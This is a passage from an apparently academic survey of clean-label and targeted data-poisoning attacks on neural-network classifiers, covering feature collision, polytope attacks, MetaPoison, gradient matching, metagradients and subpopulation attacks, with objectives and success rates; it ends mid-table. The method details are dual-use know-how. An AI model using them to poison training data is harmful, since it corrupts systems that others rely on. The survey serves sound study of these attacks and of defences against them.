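The victim was also a weak classifier. Schwarzschild and colleagues reran the fine-tuning attack on similar small AlexNets with somewhat longer training, and it succeeded in 80% of 100 trials with airplanes and frogs, so the original result was not a fluke of one network. When they replaced AlexNet with ResNet-18, which reached 87% accuracy on clean pictures in comparable conditions, the success rate was 4%. Feature collision often fails against ResNet-18 even in the easier setting where only the last layer is trained. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used 500 poisons per attack in that setting and succeeded in only 15% to 35% of trials.

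Finally, Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that the network had already learned from the clean version of the same dataset rather than starting from scratch, so the attacker in effect changes the data only for the last few epochs. The attacker also crafts the poisons on the exact weights from which those epochs begin.

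## Can poisons work on a network the attacker has never seen?

An attacker without access to the victim network's weights has to craft poisons on surrogate models. Zhu and colleagues argue that these poisons transfer less easily than adversarial examples, because the attacker cannot query the victim and must craft them before the victim's final decision boundary exists.

### Why feature collision transfers badly

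A collision in one network's feature space often does not carry over to another's. An obvious remedy is to make the poisons collide with the target in many surrogates at once. Zhu and colleagues built this version for comparison. With k poisons p_1 to p_k and m surrogates f_1 to f_m, the attacker minimises

Σ_i Σ_j ‖f_i(p_j) − f_i(t)‖² / ‖f_i(t)‖²

where i runs over the surrogates and j over the poisons. The division keeps surrogates with large feature values from dominating the sum.

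It is hard to make a poison collide with the target in every surrogate network. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). If the attacker uses 18 surrogates with 512 features each, an exact collision in all of them requires each poison to satisfy 9,216 equations, three times as many as there are numbers to adjust. Only the target itself is certain to satisfy them all, and in practice the optimisation often drifts towards it. When Zhu and colleagues altered pictures of hooks to collide with a picture of a fish, the fish's tail became visible in one poison and almost the whole fish in another, which a human labeller could notice. Even a perfect collision in every surrogate would not guarantee one in the victim's network.

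### Surrounding the target

The Convex Polytope attack by Zhu and colleagues therefore requires only that several poisons surround the target. The convex polytope of a set of points contains all their weighted averages, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. For two points it is the line segment between them, and for three it is usually a triangle.

The attack relies on a proposition about linear classifiers, such as the last layer of a network. If the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, every linear classifier that gives all the poisons a certain label also gives the target that label. Otherwise, some linear classifier gives all the poisons that label but gives the target a different one.

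Suppose there are two features, with poisons at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the target at (0, 0). A linear score w1 x1 + w2 x2 + c equals c + w1 at the first poison, c − w1 at the second and c at the target. If the poisons' scores have the same sign, the target's score has that sign too, because it is the average of theirs. So no straight boundary can have both poisons on one side and the target on the other. Poisons at (0.1, 0) and (0.2, 0) are much closer to the target but don't guarantee this, since a boundary at x1 = 0.05 separates them from it.

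The same averaging proves one half of the proposition in general. The score for the poisons' label minus the score for any rival label is linear in the features, so its value at the target is a weighted average of its values at the poisons. Those values are all positive, so the target's value is positive too.

For the other half, suppose the target is outside the polytope, and let u be the point of the polytope nearest to it. Every poison must be on u's side of the flat boundary that lies halfway between u and the target, at right angles to the line joining them. If one were not, moving from u towards that poison would at first reduce the distance to the target, so u would not be the nearest point. This boundary therefore gives all the poisons one label and the target another.

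An attacker cannot count on the guarantee in an unseen network. It requires the victim's last layer to give every poison the label it has in the training data, and the target to be inside the polytope in the victim's feature space. The second condition will almost never hold exactly, because five poisons span at most four dimensions and a feature space usually has hundreds. Success therefore depends on how far the target is from the polytope. Suppose the attack still works up to some distance ρ. Feature collision requires the target to be within ρ of one of the poisons, whereas the polytope attack allows it to be within ρ of any point in the polytope, which is a larger region and so tolerates more error.

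### Crafting the polytope

To bring the target close to the polytope in all m surrogates, the attacker minimises

½ Σ_i ‖f_i(t) − Σ_j c_ij f_i(p_j)‖² / ‖f_i(t)‖²

Here c_ij is the weight of poison j in surrogate i. The weights in each surrogate must be zero or more and add up to one, but they can differ between surrogates. No pixel value may change by more than ε.

The attacker repeats three steps for up to 4,000 rounds:

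1. Keep the pictures fixed and find the best weights for each surrogate, using forward-backward splitting.
2. Keep the weights fixed and take one gradient step on the pixels of all the poisons.
3. Cut back any change larger than ε.

In the earlier count, each poison had to satisfy 9,216 equations from 18 surrogates. Now all five poisons together have to satisfy 9,216 equations, and they have 15,360 numbers to adjust. This is only a rough guide, because the equations are not linear and ε limits the changes, but it fits Zhu and colleagues' observation that the poisons showed almost no trace of the target. The pictures were still visibly altered, though. The attack used an ε of 25.5 on the scale of 0 to 255, and when Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced it, they got at least one extremely noisy airplane.

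More surrogates should make poisons transfer better, but each one takes up memory. Zhu and colleagues used dropout to vary the surrogates they had. Dropout switches off each unit in a layer at random with probability p and multiplies the remaining outputs by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average the same. Every round then uses slightly different versions of the surrogates, so the poisons cannot depend on the details of any one version. In one example they plotted, dropout brought the target much closer to the polytope in the victim's feature space.

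Full fine-tuning changes the feature space after the attacker has built the polytope. To address this, Zhu and colleagues divided each surrogate into blocks of layers and surrounded the target in the features after every block. They reasoned that a classifier using only early features generalises worse, so the target is more likely to lie away from the rest of its class in those features. The shallower networks formed by the early blocks also add variety to the surrogates.

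### How often the poisons transferred

Zhu and colleagues pretrained all their networks on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images. Each victim then trained on 500 other images, 50 from each class, and five of the 50 ship images were poisons. The attacker wanted the victim to classify a particular frog image as a ship, and the experiment tested 50 such targets. The victims had eight different architectures. In the test of last-layer training, the surrogates included six of these architectures, with different weights, but not ResNet18 or DenseNet121. The victims trained long enough to overfit the 500 images, which helps the attacker.

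With last-layer training, feature collision against the whole set of surrogates never exceeded a 50% success rate on any victim, while the polytope attack reached about 50% or more on most of them. Schwarzschild and colleagues object that the comparison was unequal, because one attack had a fixed limit on pixel changes and the other had only a penalty. Their own benchmark applies one tighter limit to both attacks and provides a single surrogate. There, the polytope attack had a 7% success rate on unseen architectures, no better than feature collision. The polytope attack's advantage may therefore depend on having many surrogates, a large ε, or both.

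Under full fine-tuning, poisons crafted only on the last layer's features almost never worked, and their success rate was zero even on ResNet50, one of the surrogate architectures. Poisons crafted on several layers' features succeeded more than 60% of the time on each of the four surrogate architectures in this test. They rarely worked on GoogLeNet, which Zhu and colleagues attributed to its design being less similar to the surrogates' designs.

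The attacker still knew something about these victims, having trained the surrogates on the same 48,000 images. When Zhu and colleagues used surrogates that shared no training images with the victim, poisons still transferred to unseen architectures under last-layer training, and they concluded that the attack may remain powerful without the victim's training data. A later test suggests this was optimistic. In *Bullseye Polytope*, Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) pretrained victims on 2,400 images per class and surrogates on a different 2,400 per class, and the Convex Polytope attack succeeded only 20% to 25% of the time. Both sets came from CIFAR-10, so even these surrogates had learned from images very similar to the victims'.

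### Moving the target to the centre

The Convex Polytope objective falls to zero as soon as the target is inside the polytope, even at the edge. In the example with two poisons, a target at (0.99, 0) scores the same as one at (0, 0), although nearly all the weight then falls on the poison at (1, 0). Aghakhani and colleagues saw similarly uneven weights from the start of real attacks, because the step that chooses the weights gives more to poisons already close to the target.

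The Bullseye Polytope attack sets every weight to 1/k, so the target has to be at the average of the k poisons and the attack depends less on any one of them. Suppose each poison's features in the victim's network differ from what the attacker expected by an independent random error of similar size. The variance of the weighted average is then proportional to the sum of the squared weights. For five poisons, this sum is 0.2 with equal weights, but about 0.81 if one poison has a weight of 0.9 and the others split the rest equally.

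Zhu and colleagues described feature collision with several poisons as the equal-weight case of their own objective. Aghakhani and colleagues correct this. If the target is at (0, 0) and the poisons are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the poisons' average is exactly on the target and the Bullseye objective is zero, but feature collision would still pull both poisons inwards.

An experiment with nine sets of fixed but uneven weights tested whether the central position itself matters, and not just using fixed weights. More even weights generally gave higher success rates, especially on unseen architectures.

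Fixed weights also save time. With 18 surrogates, the original attack took about 17 hours to craft five poisons, and about 15 of those hours were spent choosing the weights. The next table compares the two attacks under last-layer training after 800 rounds, with success rates averaged over the eight victims.

| | Convex Polytope | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Success with 5 poisons | 37.25% | 42.5% |
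| Success with 10 poisons | 51.25% | 57.75% |
| Time to craft 10 poisons | 603 minutes | 7 minutes |

The difference with five poisons is 21 of 400 attempts, all on the same 50 frogs, so it is weak evidence by itself. The result was much clearer with full fine-tuning, where Aghakhani and colleagues averaged each poison's features over three random draws of dropout in every round. Their success rate was 26.75 percentage points higher than Convex Polytope's, and crafting the poisons took 98 minutes instead of 1,180. Neither attack transferred to GoogLeNet.

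Aghakhani and colleagues also found that attacks usually failed because the victim's 500 images included ordinary frogs very close to the target. In most of these cases, the victim classified some of the poisons as frogs, which breaks the first condition of the guarantee. Overall, when there were five poisons, victims labelled about 84% of them "ship". Increasing the number of poisons from three to ten raised the success rate from 28% to 57.75%. The extra poisons generally helped by making it more likely that poisons near the target would outnumber the clean frogs there, rather than by placing the target more exactly at the centre.

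Allowing larger pixel changes raised the success rate from 33% at an ε of about 8 out of 255 to 42.5% at 25.5, but going beyond that brought no clear gain. Averaged over all 90 pairs of classes, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in about 41% of attempts, close to the 47% for frogs and ships, although it did much worse when the attacker wanted the image classified as "airplane" or "deer".

All these attacks assume that the attacker has the exact picture the victim will later classify. But an attacker who wants a photograph of a car to be misclassified does not know its angle or lighting in advance. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore averaged the features of several photographs of the same car and centred the poisons on that average. When only the last layer was trained, this succeeded on about 50% of photographs from angles the attacker had not used. That was over 16 percentage points more than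 with a single photograph, using the same number of poisons.

### One surrogate instead of many

Guo and Liu (2020), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, propose an attack that needs only one public pretrained network. The attacker retrains a copy of this network with the target mislabelled as the base class, then crafts a poison that looks like the base image to a person but has features close to the target's and far from the base image's. The retrained copy must also assign the poison to the base class with nearly 100% confidence. Guo and Liu argue that, because the poison has few of the base image's features, this confidence can only come from features it shares with the target, and that the victim will also learn to associate those features with the base class.

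They report success rates close to 100%, even when the public network was clearly less accurate than the victim. But the argument assumes that both networks extract similar features from the poison, and feature collision worked poorly in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues because that assumption did not hold.

### Tests on newer networks

In most recent tests of these attacks, the attacker has the victim's feature extractor. Xu and colleagues say they chose this setup because success rates drop severely when the attacker has to use surrogate networks. They left out Convex Polytope because one attack took more than an hour, compared with 100 seconds for Bullseye Polytope. When the attacker knew the victim's ResNet-18 and only the last layer was trained, Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 94.7% of the targets that clean networks had classified least consistently and 49.8% of those they had classified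 most consistently. Han and colleagues report success rates of 95% to 100% on a known ResNet-18 with 500 poisons. In *PIFC-CLD*, Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues (2026) used the attack on a WideResNet to test a method for tracing poisons. All of these victims are convolutional networks whose designs were several years old when tested.

There is less evidence about transformers, which now compete with convolutional networks in image recognition. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) applies feature collision to CLIP and BLIP, pretrained networks that relate pictures to text, but it crafts the poisons on the victim's own frozen image encoder, so it doesn't test transfer to an unseen network. *IU* (2026) tests transfer between the two families with a backdoor attack whose trigger is generated on a convolutional network. The trigger transferred well to other convolutional networks and less well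 to a vision transformer, where it still succeeded 75.4% of the time with 0.62% of the training data poisoned. Polytope poisons could do much worse, because they don't add a trigger to the test picture.

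## Can a network trained from scratch be poisoned?

If the victim trains a network from random weights, the attacker has no feature space to target until training ends. The attacker therefore has to work out how the poisons will affect training, as Biggio and colleagues did for support vector machines.

### A problem inside a problem

Write P for the poisons, t for the target, y_adv for the label the attacker wants the target to get, and θ for the network's weights. The attacker wants to solve

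minimise over P: L(t, y_adv; θ*(P))

where θ*(P) is the θ that minimises L_train(clean data and P; θ).

The loss in the first line, called the adversarial loss, is small when the trained network gives the target the attacker's label. The second line is the victim's ordinary training. This is a bilevel problem because one optimisation contains another. Each choice of poisons leads to different trained weights, and the attacker can judge the poisons only by using those weights. Zhao and colleagues describe the targeted version as a min-min problem, since both levels minimise a loss. An attacker who wants to ruin overall accuracy maximises the outer loss instead.

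A model with a single weight w can learn the average of ten numbers by minimising the mean of ½(w − x)². If nine of the numbers are 0 and an attacker chooses the tenth, p, training ends at w = p/10. This formula is simple enough to solve for p, so an attacker who wants w to be 1 chooses p = 10.

Deep networks have no such formula. Trying poisons at random and training a network on each set won't work, because 500 CIFAR-10 pictures contain about 1.5 million adjustable numbers. The attacker needs a gradient that gives the direction in which to change every pixel. By the chain rule, this gradient combines how the trained weights change with the poisons, which is hard to compute, and how the adversarial loss changes with the weights, which is easy.

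### Why the exact gradient is out of reach

One way to get it uses the fact that the training gradient is zero at a minimum. If a poison changes slightly, the weights must shift by just enough to make the gradient zero again. This gives

dθ*/dP = −H⁻¹M

where M records how the training gradient changes with the poisons' pixels. H, the Hessian, records how it changes with the weights. In the example with ten numbers, H is 1 and M is −1/10, so w changes by a tenth of any change in p, as it should.

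The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. The small digit network that Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked has over 450,000 weights, so its Hessian has about 200 billion entries, or 800 gigabytes at four bytes each. The attacker would have to invert this matrix after every change to the poisons. The formula also assumes that training has reached an exact minimum, which rarely happens with deep networks.

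The other way is to treat training as one long calculation and differentiate through each step. Software can do this automatically, but it has to store the intermediate results. Storing them would take terabytes even for a toy network trained on handwritten digits, according to *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025).

An exact gradient would also be exact for only one training run. The victim picks the initial weights and the order of the pictures at random, and different choices lead to different final weights. An attacker therefore needs poisons that work on most runs, including ones they cannot reproduce.

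### Influence functions

Koh and Liang took the Hessian route, using a tool from 1970s and 1980s statistics called the influence function. Suppose the attacker changes the pixels of one training picture z by a small amount δ. With n training pictures, the loss on the target changes by approximately

−(1/n) ∇_θL(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ [∇_x∇_θL(z)] δ

This is easiest to read from right to left. The term in square brackets turns the pixel change into a change in z's training gradient. H⁻¹ turns that into a change in the trained weights, accounting for how the other training pictures limit that change, and ∇_θL(t) turns the change in weights into a change in the target's loss. Koh and Liang find H⁻¹∇_θL(t) without writing out H, by repeatedly multiplying H by a vector. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

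Koh and Liang's attack nudges each pixel of a training picture in whichever direction raises the loss on the target's correct label, retrains the last layer, and repeats this 100 times. They tested it on the dog-against-fish task, with the same frozen Inception network that *Poison Frogs* later used. Altering one of the 1,800 training pictures gave a success rate of 57%, and altering two raised it to 77%. With ten altered pictures, the attack failed on only one of 591 targets. A single altered picture aimed at 30 photographs of Koh's dog changed the network's answer on 16 of them.

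The changes were so small that every pixel still rounded to its original value on the 0 to 255 scale. Saving the pictures in an ordinary image format would presumably remove the changes, so the attacker would have to deliver the pictures to the victim in unrounded form, which makes the attack less practical.

Training only the last layer is also the easiest case for the formula, because the training loss then has no false minima. Koh and Liang tested the approximation on a convolutional network that had not finished training, and the predicted effects of removing a picture correlated well with the actual effects (0.86), but the network had only 2,616 weights. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that the estimates were fairly accurate in small networks, often wrong in deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50, and very imprecise at the scale of ImageNet.

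*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) shows that influence estimates are often poor even for logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, once the number of weights is comparable to the number of examples. The estimates also tend to understate the effect of removing data. Koh and Liang's attack met this condition, with 2,048 features and 1,800 pictures. It probably worked because they retrained after every update, so each new estimate started from the true weights and errors could not build up. Retraining that often takes little computation for one layer but a great deal for a whole network.

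*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that a recent attack called Infusion (Rosser and colleagues, 2026) uses influence functions to choose and alter existing training examples. The attack changes a model's behaviour reliably only in vision tasks, and its effects fade as transformers and language models are trained for longer.

### Tracing training backwards

Back-gradient optimisation, which Muñoz-González and colleagues used, differentiates through the steps of training without storing them. The attacker trains a network for a limited number of steps, T, and keeps only the final weights. They then work backwards. At each step they add that step's contribution to the poison's gradient, and recover the previous weights by undoing the update:

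w_(t−1) = w_t + η∇L(w_t)

This saves a lot of memory, and stopping early saves time. Muñoz-González and colleagues used between 60 and 200 steps for most of their models.

They say that plain gradient descent with a fixed step size can be traced back exactly, but the formula is only approximate because it uses the gradient at the later weights instead of the earlier ones. In the example with ten numbers, suppose p is 0, w starts at 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. One step takes w to 0.9, and undoing it with the gradient at 0.9 gives 0.99 instead of 1. Such errors can accumulate over many steps. Engstrom and colleagues also count plain stochastic gradient descent among the methods that cannot be reversed, and warn of problems with numerical precision.

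The method worked on simple models. In one test on logistic regression, the attacker tried to make the model classify handwritten 8s as 3s. Poisons making up less than 4% of the training data raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50%. But poisons crafted for logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network.

### MetaPoison

Huang and colleagues kept the idea of differentiating through training and cut the number of steps to two. Starting from a surrogate with weights θ0, their attack, MetaPoison, computes

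θ1 = θ0 − α∇_θL_train(P; θ0)

θ2 = θ1 − α∇_θL_train(P; θ1)

P_new = P − β∇_P L_adv(θ2)

Here α is the learning rate, β is the step size for the poisons, and L_train is the training loss on both the clean pictures and the poisons. The attacker simulates two training steps, measures the adversarial loss after them, and changes the poisons to lower it.

Poisons crafted this way on a single surrogate overfit to that network at that moment in its training. Huang and colleagues therefore used 24 surrogates at staggered stages, from barely trained to about 24 epochs, and averaged the adversarial loss over all of them. After each update to the poisons, every surrogate trains for one more epoch on clean data. A surrogate that has reached the final epoch restarts from new random weights. The poisons thus have to steer training toward the attacker's goal from many different weights, both early and late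 in training. The poisons are finished after 60 updates.

Huang and colleagues give several reasons for taking so few steps. One is an earlier theorem that the error from cutting the calculation short shrinks exponentially as steps are added. Exponential shrinkage can still be slow, so this is weaker support than it seems. In the example with ten numbers, with a learning rate of 0.1, two steps give a derivative of 0.019 instead of the true 0.1, so the error has shrunk by only 19%. The sign is correct, however, and the attacker may need only a rough direction.

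Their point about generalisation is more convincing. The attacker doesn't know the victim's initial weights or batch order, so a precise gradient through one long training run contains a lot of detail specific to that run. Looking only a short way ahead and averaging over many surrogates leaves out most of that detail. Numerical errors also grow with each extra step.

Under full fine-tuning, about 25 poisons among 50,000 images were enough for 100% success. Huang and colleagues plotted the features of five poisons from one successful attack in this setting and found that they did not collide with the target's. The poisons' features were not among those of the target's class, but training still moved the target across the decision boundary into the poisons' class.

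MetaPoison attacked ten target pictures for each pair of classes and trained six victim networks from scratch per target. No pixel could change by more than 8 out of 255, apart from a slight shift in colours. With 1% of the training data poisoned, between 40% and 90% of victims gave the target the attacker's label, depending on the architecture and the classes. Feature collision, tested on getting birds labelled "dog", had a 0% success rate at every proportion of poisoned data tried. MetaPoison's success rate fell most steeply between 1% and 0.1%, although even one altered dog picture occasionally worked on ResNet20.

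Poisoning 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set meant altering a tenth of the dog images, because all the poisons came from that class and each class has only 5,000 of the 50,000 training images.

MetaPoison uses the adversarial loss directly, so the poisons don't have to come from the class the attacker wants the target assigned to. Huang and colleagues altered pictures of birds so that a target bird would be classified as something else, as a person might alter their own photographs to avoid later recognition. With a much larger budget of 10%, this worked on all 20 victims for birds and 95% of victims for airplanes. They also spread a 10% budget over all ten classes and got a bird classified as the class they chose in 40% to 50% of cases.

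The poisons usually survived changes in the victim's learning rate, batch size and architecture. Those crafted on ResNet20 succeeded over 70% of the time on two quite different networks, but poisons crafted on one of these, VGG13, did much worse on ResNet20. In a real black-box test, Huang and colleagues also uploaded poisoned data to Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a classifier without revealing its architecture or methods. With a budget of 0.5%, the poisons succeeded more than 15% of the time, but only 20 models were trained, so this was only a handful of successes.

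By default, the victim networks in these experiments were trained without data augmentation, the common practice of randomly shifting and flipping pictures during training. Huang and colleagues found that adding it reduced success somewhat. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) reran MetaPoison on a larger network, ResNet-18, with augmentation, other standard training practices and randomly chosen pairs of classes. The attack succeeded 42.5% of the time.

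### Gradient matching

*Witches' Brew* introduced a simpler attack that needs only one surrogate and no look-ahead. Adding a mislabelled target to the training set works as an attack because each training step on it follows the gradient of the adversarial loss. A clean-label attacker cannot add the mislabelled target, but can craft poisons whose gradients point in the same direction.

Take a surrogate already trained on clean data and keep its weights fixed. Let g_t be the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the loss on the target with the attacker's label. Let g_P be the sum of the corresponding gradients for the poisons with their own, correct labels. The attacker minimises

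1 − (g_t · g_P) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_P‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The whole expression is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposed.

When the gradients are aligned, each training step that fits the poisons, which are pictures of dogs, also pushes the network towards classifying the target as a dog. If the victim takes a small step against the poisons' gradient g_P, with learning rate α, the adversarial loss, whose gradient is g_t, falls by approximately α(g_t · g_P). For example, if g_t is (3, 4), g_P is (4, 3) and α is 0.01, the cosine is 0.96 and the loss falls by about 0.24. If g_P is (4, −3) instead, the gradients are at right angles and the loss stays about the same.

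This calculation also links the three main approximations. MetaPoison would calculate the same drop in loss, α(g_t · g_P), if it simulated one small training step instead of two. The influence function also gives this value for adding a little weight to the poisons, if the Hessian is left out. Koh and Liang had shown that leaving it out gives misleading results when the goal is to find which ordinary training images matter. An attacker's task is easier because they can keep altering the poisons until the alignment is strong.

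Geiping and colleagues prove that the adversarial loss falls at every step if the whole training gradient stays aligned with g_t and the steps are small enough. How small depends on the cosine between the two and on the size of the adversarial gradient relative to the training gradient. (The printed proposition inverts this ratio, but the proof has it right.) The proof leaves a large gap, because the attacker aligns only the poisons' share of the gradient, and only at one set of weights, while the victim passes through many others. The theorem also guarantees only that the adversarial loss eventually levels off, which could happen before the target is misclassified.

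To test whether the alignment carries over, Geiping and colleagues tracked it while training two ResNet-18 networks, one on clean data and one on poisoned data. Early on, the training gradient was aligned with the adversarial gradient in both networks. In the clean network, the cosine similarity between the two gradients then turned negative, so ordinary training pushed the target away from the attacker's label. In the poisoned network, it stayed positive on average in every epoch.

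The attack compares gradient directions because gradient size varies enormously during training, and no fixed set of poisons could match it throughout. Matching size as well reduced success on ResNet-18 from about 91% to 61%, although it improved success on very narrow networks.

The attacker picks pictures from the class they want the target to join, adds random changes within the perturbation bound, and adjusts those changes for 250 steps. At every step, they also shift and flip the poisons at random to match the augmentation the victim will use. They repeat the process from eight different random starts and keep the set with the best alignment. In tests with a 1% budget and an ε of 16 out of 255, the attack succeeded every time on victims that did not use augmentation. On victims that did, it succeeded 32.5% of the time when the attacker did not allow for augmentation and about 91% of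 the time when the attacker did.

### How often gradient matching works

Geiping and colleagues put other attacks' objectives into the same procedure and compared them on CIFAR-10 with a 1% budget. Every victim network started from random weights. Each figure covers ten targets, with eight victims per target, and the standard errors range from about 1 to 13 percentage points.

| Attack | Six-layer network (ε = 32) | ResNet-18 (ε = 16) |
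|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90% |
| Bullseye Polytope objective | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Feature collision | 52.5% | 1.25% |
| MetaPoison (ε = 16 in both columns) | 35% | 42.5% |

Feature collision worked more than half the time on the small network, even though that network was trained from scratch. The 0% success rate that Huang and colleagues reported therefore doesn't hold in general. They allowed pixel changes only a quarter as large. On ResNet-18, however, both feature-space attacks nearly always failed.

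The bound on pixel changes also matters for gradient matching. On the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, which limits pixel changes to ε = 8, the attack by Geiping and colleagues succeeded in 45% of 100 trials on ResNet-18, the architecture of their surrogate. The same poisons succeeded in 36% of trials on MobileNet-V2 and only 8% on VGG11. With six surrogates, two of each architecture, the rate on VGG11 rose to 35%, so the attacker still benefits from knowing roughly which architectures the victim might use.

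Ten targets are also few for an attack whose success varies as widely from one target to the next as Xu and colleagues found.

Gradient matching's biggest advance was to reduce the computation an attack needs. MetaPoison trains its own surrogates and repeatedly processes clean data along with the poisons, which Geiping and colleagues put at nearly 9,000 epochs' worth of computation. Gradient matching processes only the poisons and can use a published network as its surrogate. For ImageNet, which has over a million training pictures, Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison would need more than 500 days on one graphics processor, while their own attack took less than four processor-hours.

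"Witches' Brew" was the first attack to make a modern network trained from scratch on the full ImageNet dataset misclassify a chosen picture. It poisoned 0.05% of the training images, with a perturbation limit of ε = 8, and succeeded on eight of ten targets against a ResNet-18. Each target was tested on only one victim network.

The budget is also larger than it may seem, because all the poisons in this attack come from one class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of similar size, so each makes up about 0.1% of the data, as Huang and colleagues had noted. At a budget of 0.05%, the attacker altered about half the pictures in the class. At 0.1%, the budget in several of the other ImageNet tests, the attacker altered nearly all of them. Someone who uploads a few photographs and waits for a scraper to collect them would control far less of the class.

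The attack can still work after some of the poisons are removed. Geiping and colleagues removed a random half of the ImageNet training data, poisons included, before the victim trained, and all five attacks still succeeded. With 70% removed, three of the five did. The researchers also tested the attack on Google Cloud AutoML, using a single target and a much looser ε of 32. The attacker's label was the top prediction in one of five runs and among the top five in all of them.

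One set of poisons can't easily attack many unrelated targets, because the targets' gradients point in different directions. On CIFAR-10 with a 1% budget, the success rate per target fell from 90% for one target to 65% for two and 36% for four. With 16 targets and a 4% budget, it was 18%.

Gradient matching is still a standard attack. In October 2026, Han and colleagues used it as one of three representative clean-label attacks to test a defence. *Winter Soldier* (2025) adapts it to text by crafting passages whose gradients resemble that of a secret sequence the attacker wants a language model to learn.

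### Differentiating through a whole training run

Engstrom and colleagues went back to using the exact gradient, which earlier attacks had given up on. They call it a metagradient: the gradient of a training run's outcome with respect to its set-up, which can include the pixels of the training pictures.

The REPLAY algorithm saves the weights at only a few steps of the training run. When it needs the weights from another step, it restarts training from the nearest earlier saved step. The attacker must fix every random choice so that the replay matches the original run exactly. In the simplest version, memory and computing time, measured in full training runs, grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. For 1,000 steps, the attacker would store roughly 20 sets of weights instead of 1,000 and do about 11 training runs' worth of computation.

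Even when computed exactly, metagradients for ordinary training were often infinite or useless, because a tiny change to the data could send training down a different path. Engstrom and colleagues therefore modified the network so that its results varied more smoothly with the data, and the smoothest versions lost little accuracy. Among other changes, they moved its normalisation layers, replaced one kind of pooling with another and scaled down the final output.

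They then poisoned 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures (2.5%). Accuracy on test pictures the attacker had never seen fell from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack of this kind lowered accuracy by less than one point under the same limits. A real victim would not use the modified network, so Engstrom and colleagues also trained a standard network on data containing the finished poisons. Its accuracy still fell from 92.8% to 82.6%.

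This was an availability attack, and the result can't be compared directly with those of MetaPoison or gradient matching. Engstrom and colleagues argue that their task is strictly harder than targeting particular test pictures, because the damage has to extend to pictures the attacker hasn't seen. But unlike a clean-label attacker, theirs could change the labels as well as the pictures, and could give each pixel any valid value, even if the poison no longer looked like its original. The attacker also knew the clean training data and, except in the test on a standard network, the victim's training procedure.

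The experiment weakens one argument for MetaPoison's two steps. Engstrom and colleagues differentiated through all 12 epochs of training, and their poisons still worked on networks with new random weights. They started each update of the poisons with a newly initialised network and reshuffled data, much as MetaPoison keeps restarting its surrogates. Poisons computed through long training runs therefore need not overfit if the starting point keeps changing and training is smooth enough.

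In principle, the same method could attack a single target. The attacker would replace the average loss on many pictures with the adversarial loss on one, and limit the pixel changes so that each poisoned picture still matches its label. The poisoning experiment measured only overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether exact metagradients would beat gradient matching at targeted attacks, or by enough to justify retraining a network for every update.

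## Can poisoning make a classifier fail on a whole group of inputs?

The targeted attacks described so far start from the picture the attacker wants misclassified, or from several photographs of the same object. Jagielski and colleagues attack a subpopulation, a group of similar inputs, and measure success only on members of the group that the attacker has never seen.

Their paper is easy to confuse with *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018), which has the same first author. The earlier attack poisoned linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, to make its predictions worse overall. In one test on health data, it changed the predicted dose of the drug Warfarin for 75% of patients, by an average of 93%. The subpopulation attack is instead meant to leave the model's performance intact outside the chosen group.

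### Measuring the damage

If F is the filter function that defines the group (1 for members, 0 for everything else), two quantities measure the attack:

Target damage = error of the poisoned model − error of the clean model, on inputs with F(x) = 1

Collateral damage = the same difference, on inputs with F(x) = 0

If a clean network misclassifies 10% of a group and the poisoned one misclassifies 60%, the target damage is 50 percentage points, regardless of which wrong classes the networks predict. Both quantities come from test data that neither the attacker nor the victim has used, so memorising particular examples doesn't help the attacker.

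### Choosing the group

The attacker needs a group that the network can separate from the rest of the data. Otherwise the attack causes more errors on other inputs. Jagielski and colleagues propose two ways to find such a group.

FeatureMatch uses annotations to define the groups. In UTKFace, a collection of face photographs that the victim classifies by gender, each group is a combination of race and age band. In UCI Adult, a table of US census data used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, each group is a combination of education, race and gender.

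ClusterMatch needs no annotations. The attacker trains a network on their own data, records the features it computes for each example, and compresses each example's features to ten numbers. They then run k-means clustering, which assigns every example to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats. The attacker chooses one centre, and the target group is every input closer to that centre than to any other. Most of the experiments used 100 clusters.

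Clusters in feature space are easier to attack than clusters of raw pixels. On a small CIFAR-10 network, target damage averaged 18.7 points over the five worst-hit pixel clusters and 32.7 over the five worst-hit clusters from the last layer tested. ClusterMatch also did more damage than FeatureMatch in nearly every comparison. However, the attacker is limited to the groups the network happens to form. One UTKFace cluster contained mostly older white men, and others were harder to describe.

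### Adding mislabelled members

The basic attack is label flipping. If the group has m members, the attacker takes αm examples from the group in their own data, gives them all the same wrong label, and adds them to the training set. The attacker chooses the label that is least likely for these examples according to the network. At α = 1, there are as many poisons as genuine members.

Giving dozens of similar training examples the same wrong label can make a network misclassify new inputs like them, because it can learn that label for the whole region of feature space around the examples. The attack is simple and works on text and tables as well as images. It is not a clean-label attack, so relabelling the data by hand would undo it.

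### How much damage the attack did

For CIFAR-10, Jagielski and colleagues gave 25,000 training images to the victim and the other 25,000 to the attacker. The victim fully fine-tuned VGG-16, a convolutional network with 134 million weights, pretrained on ImageNet. The researchers also fine-tuned VGG-16 on UTKFace, and the language model BERT to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The table gives target damage in percentage points for clusters found with ClusterMatch.

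| | CIFAR-10 | UTKFace | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training examples | 25,000 | 7,000 | 12,500 |
| Accuracy before poisoning | 86.3% | 96.3% | 91.3% |
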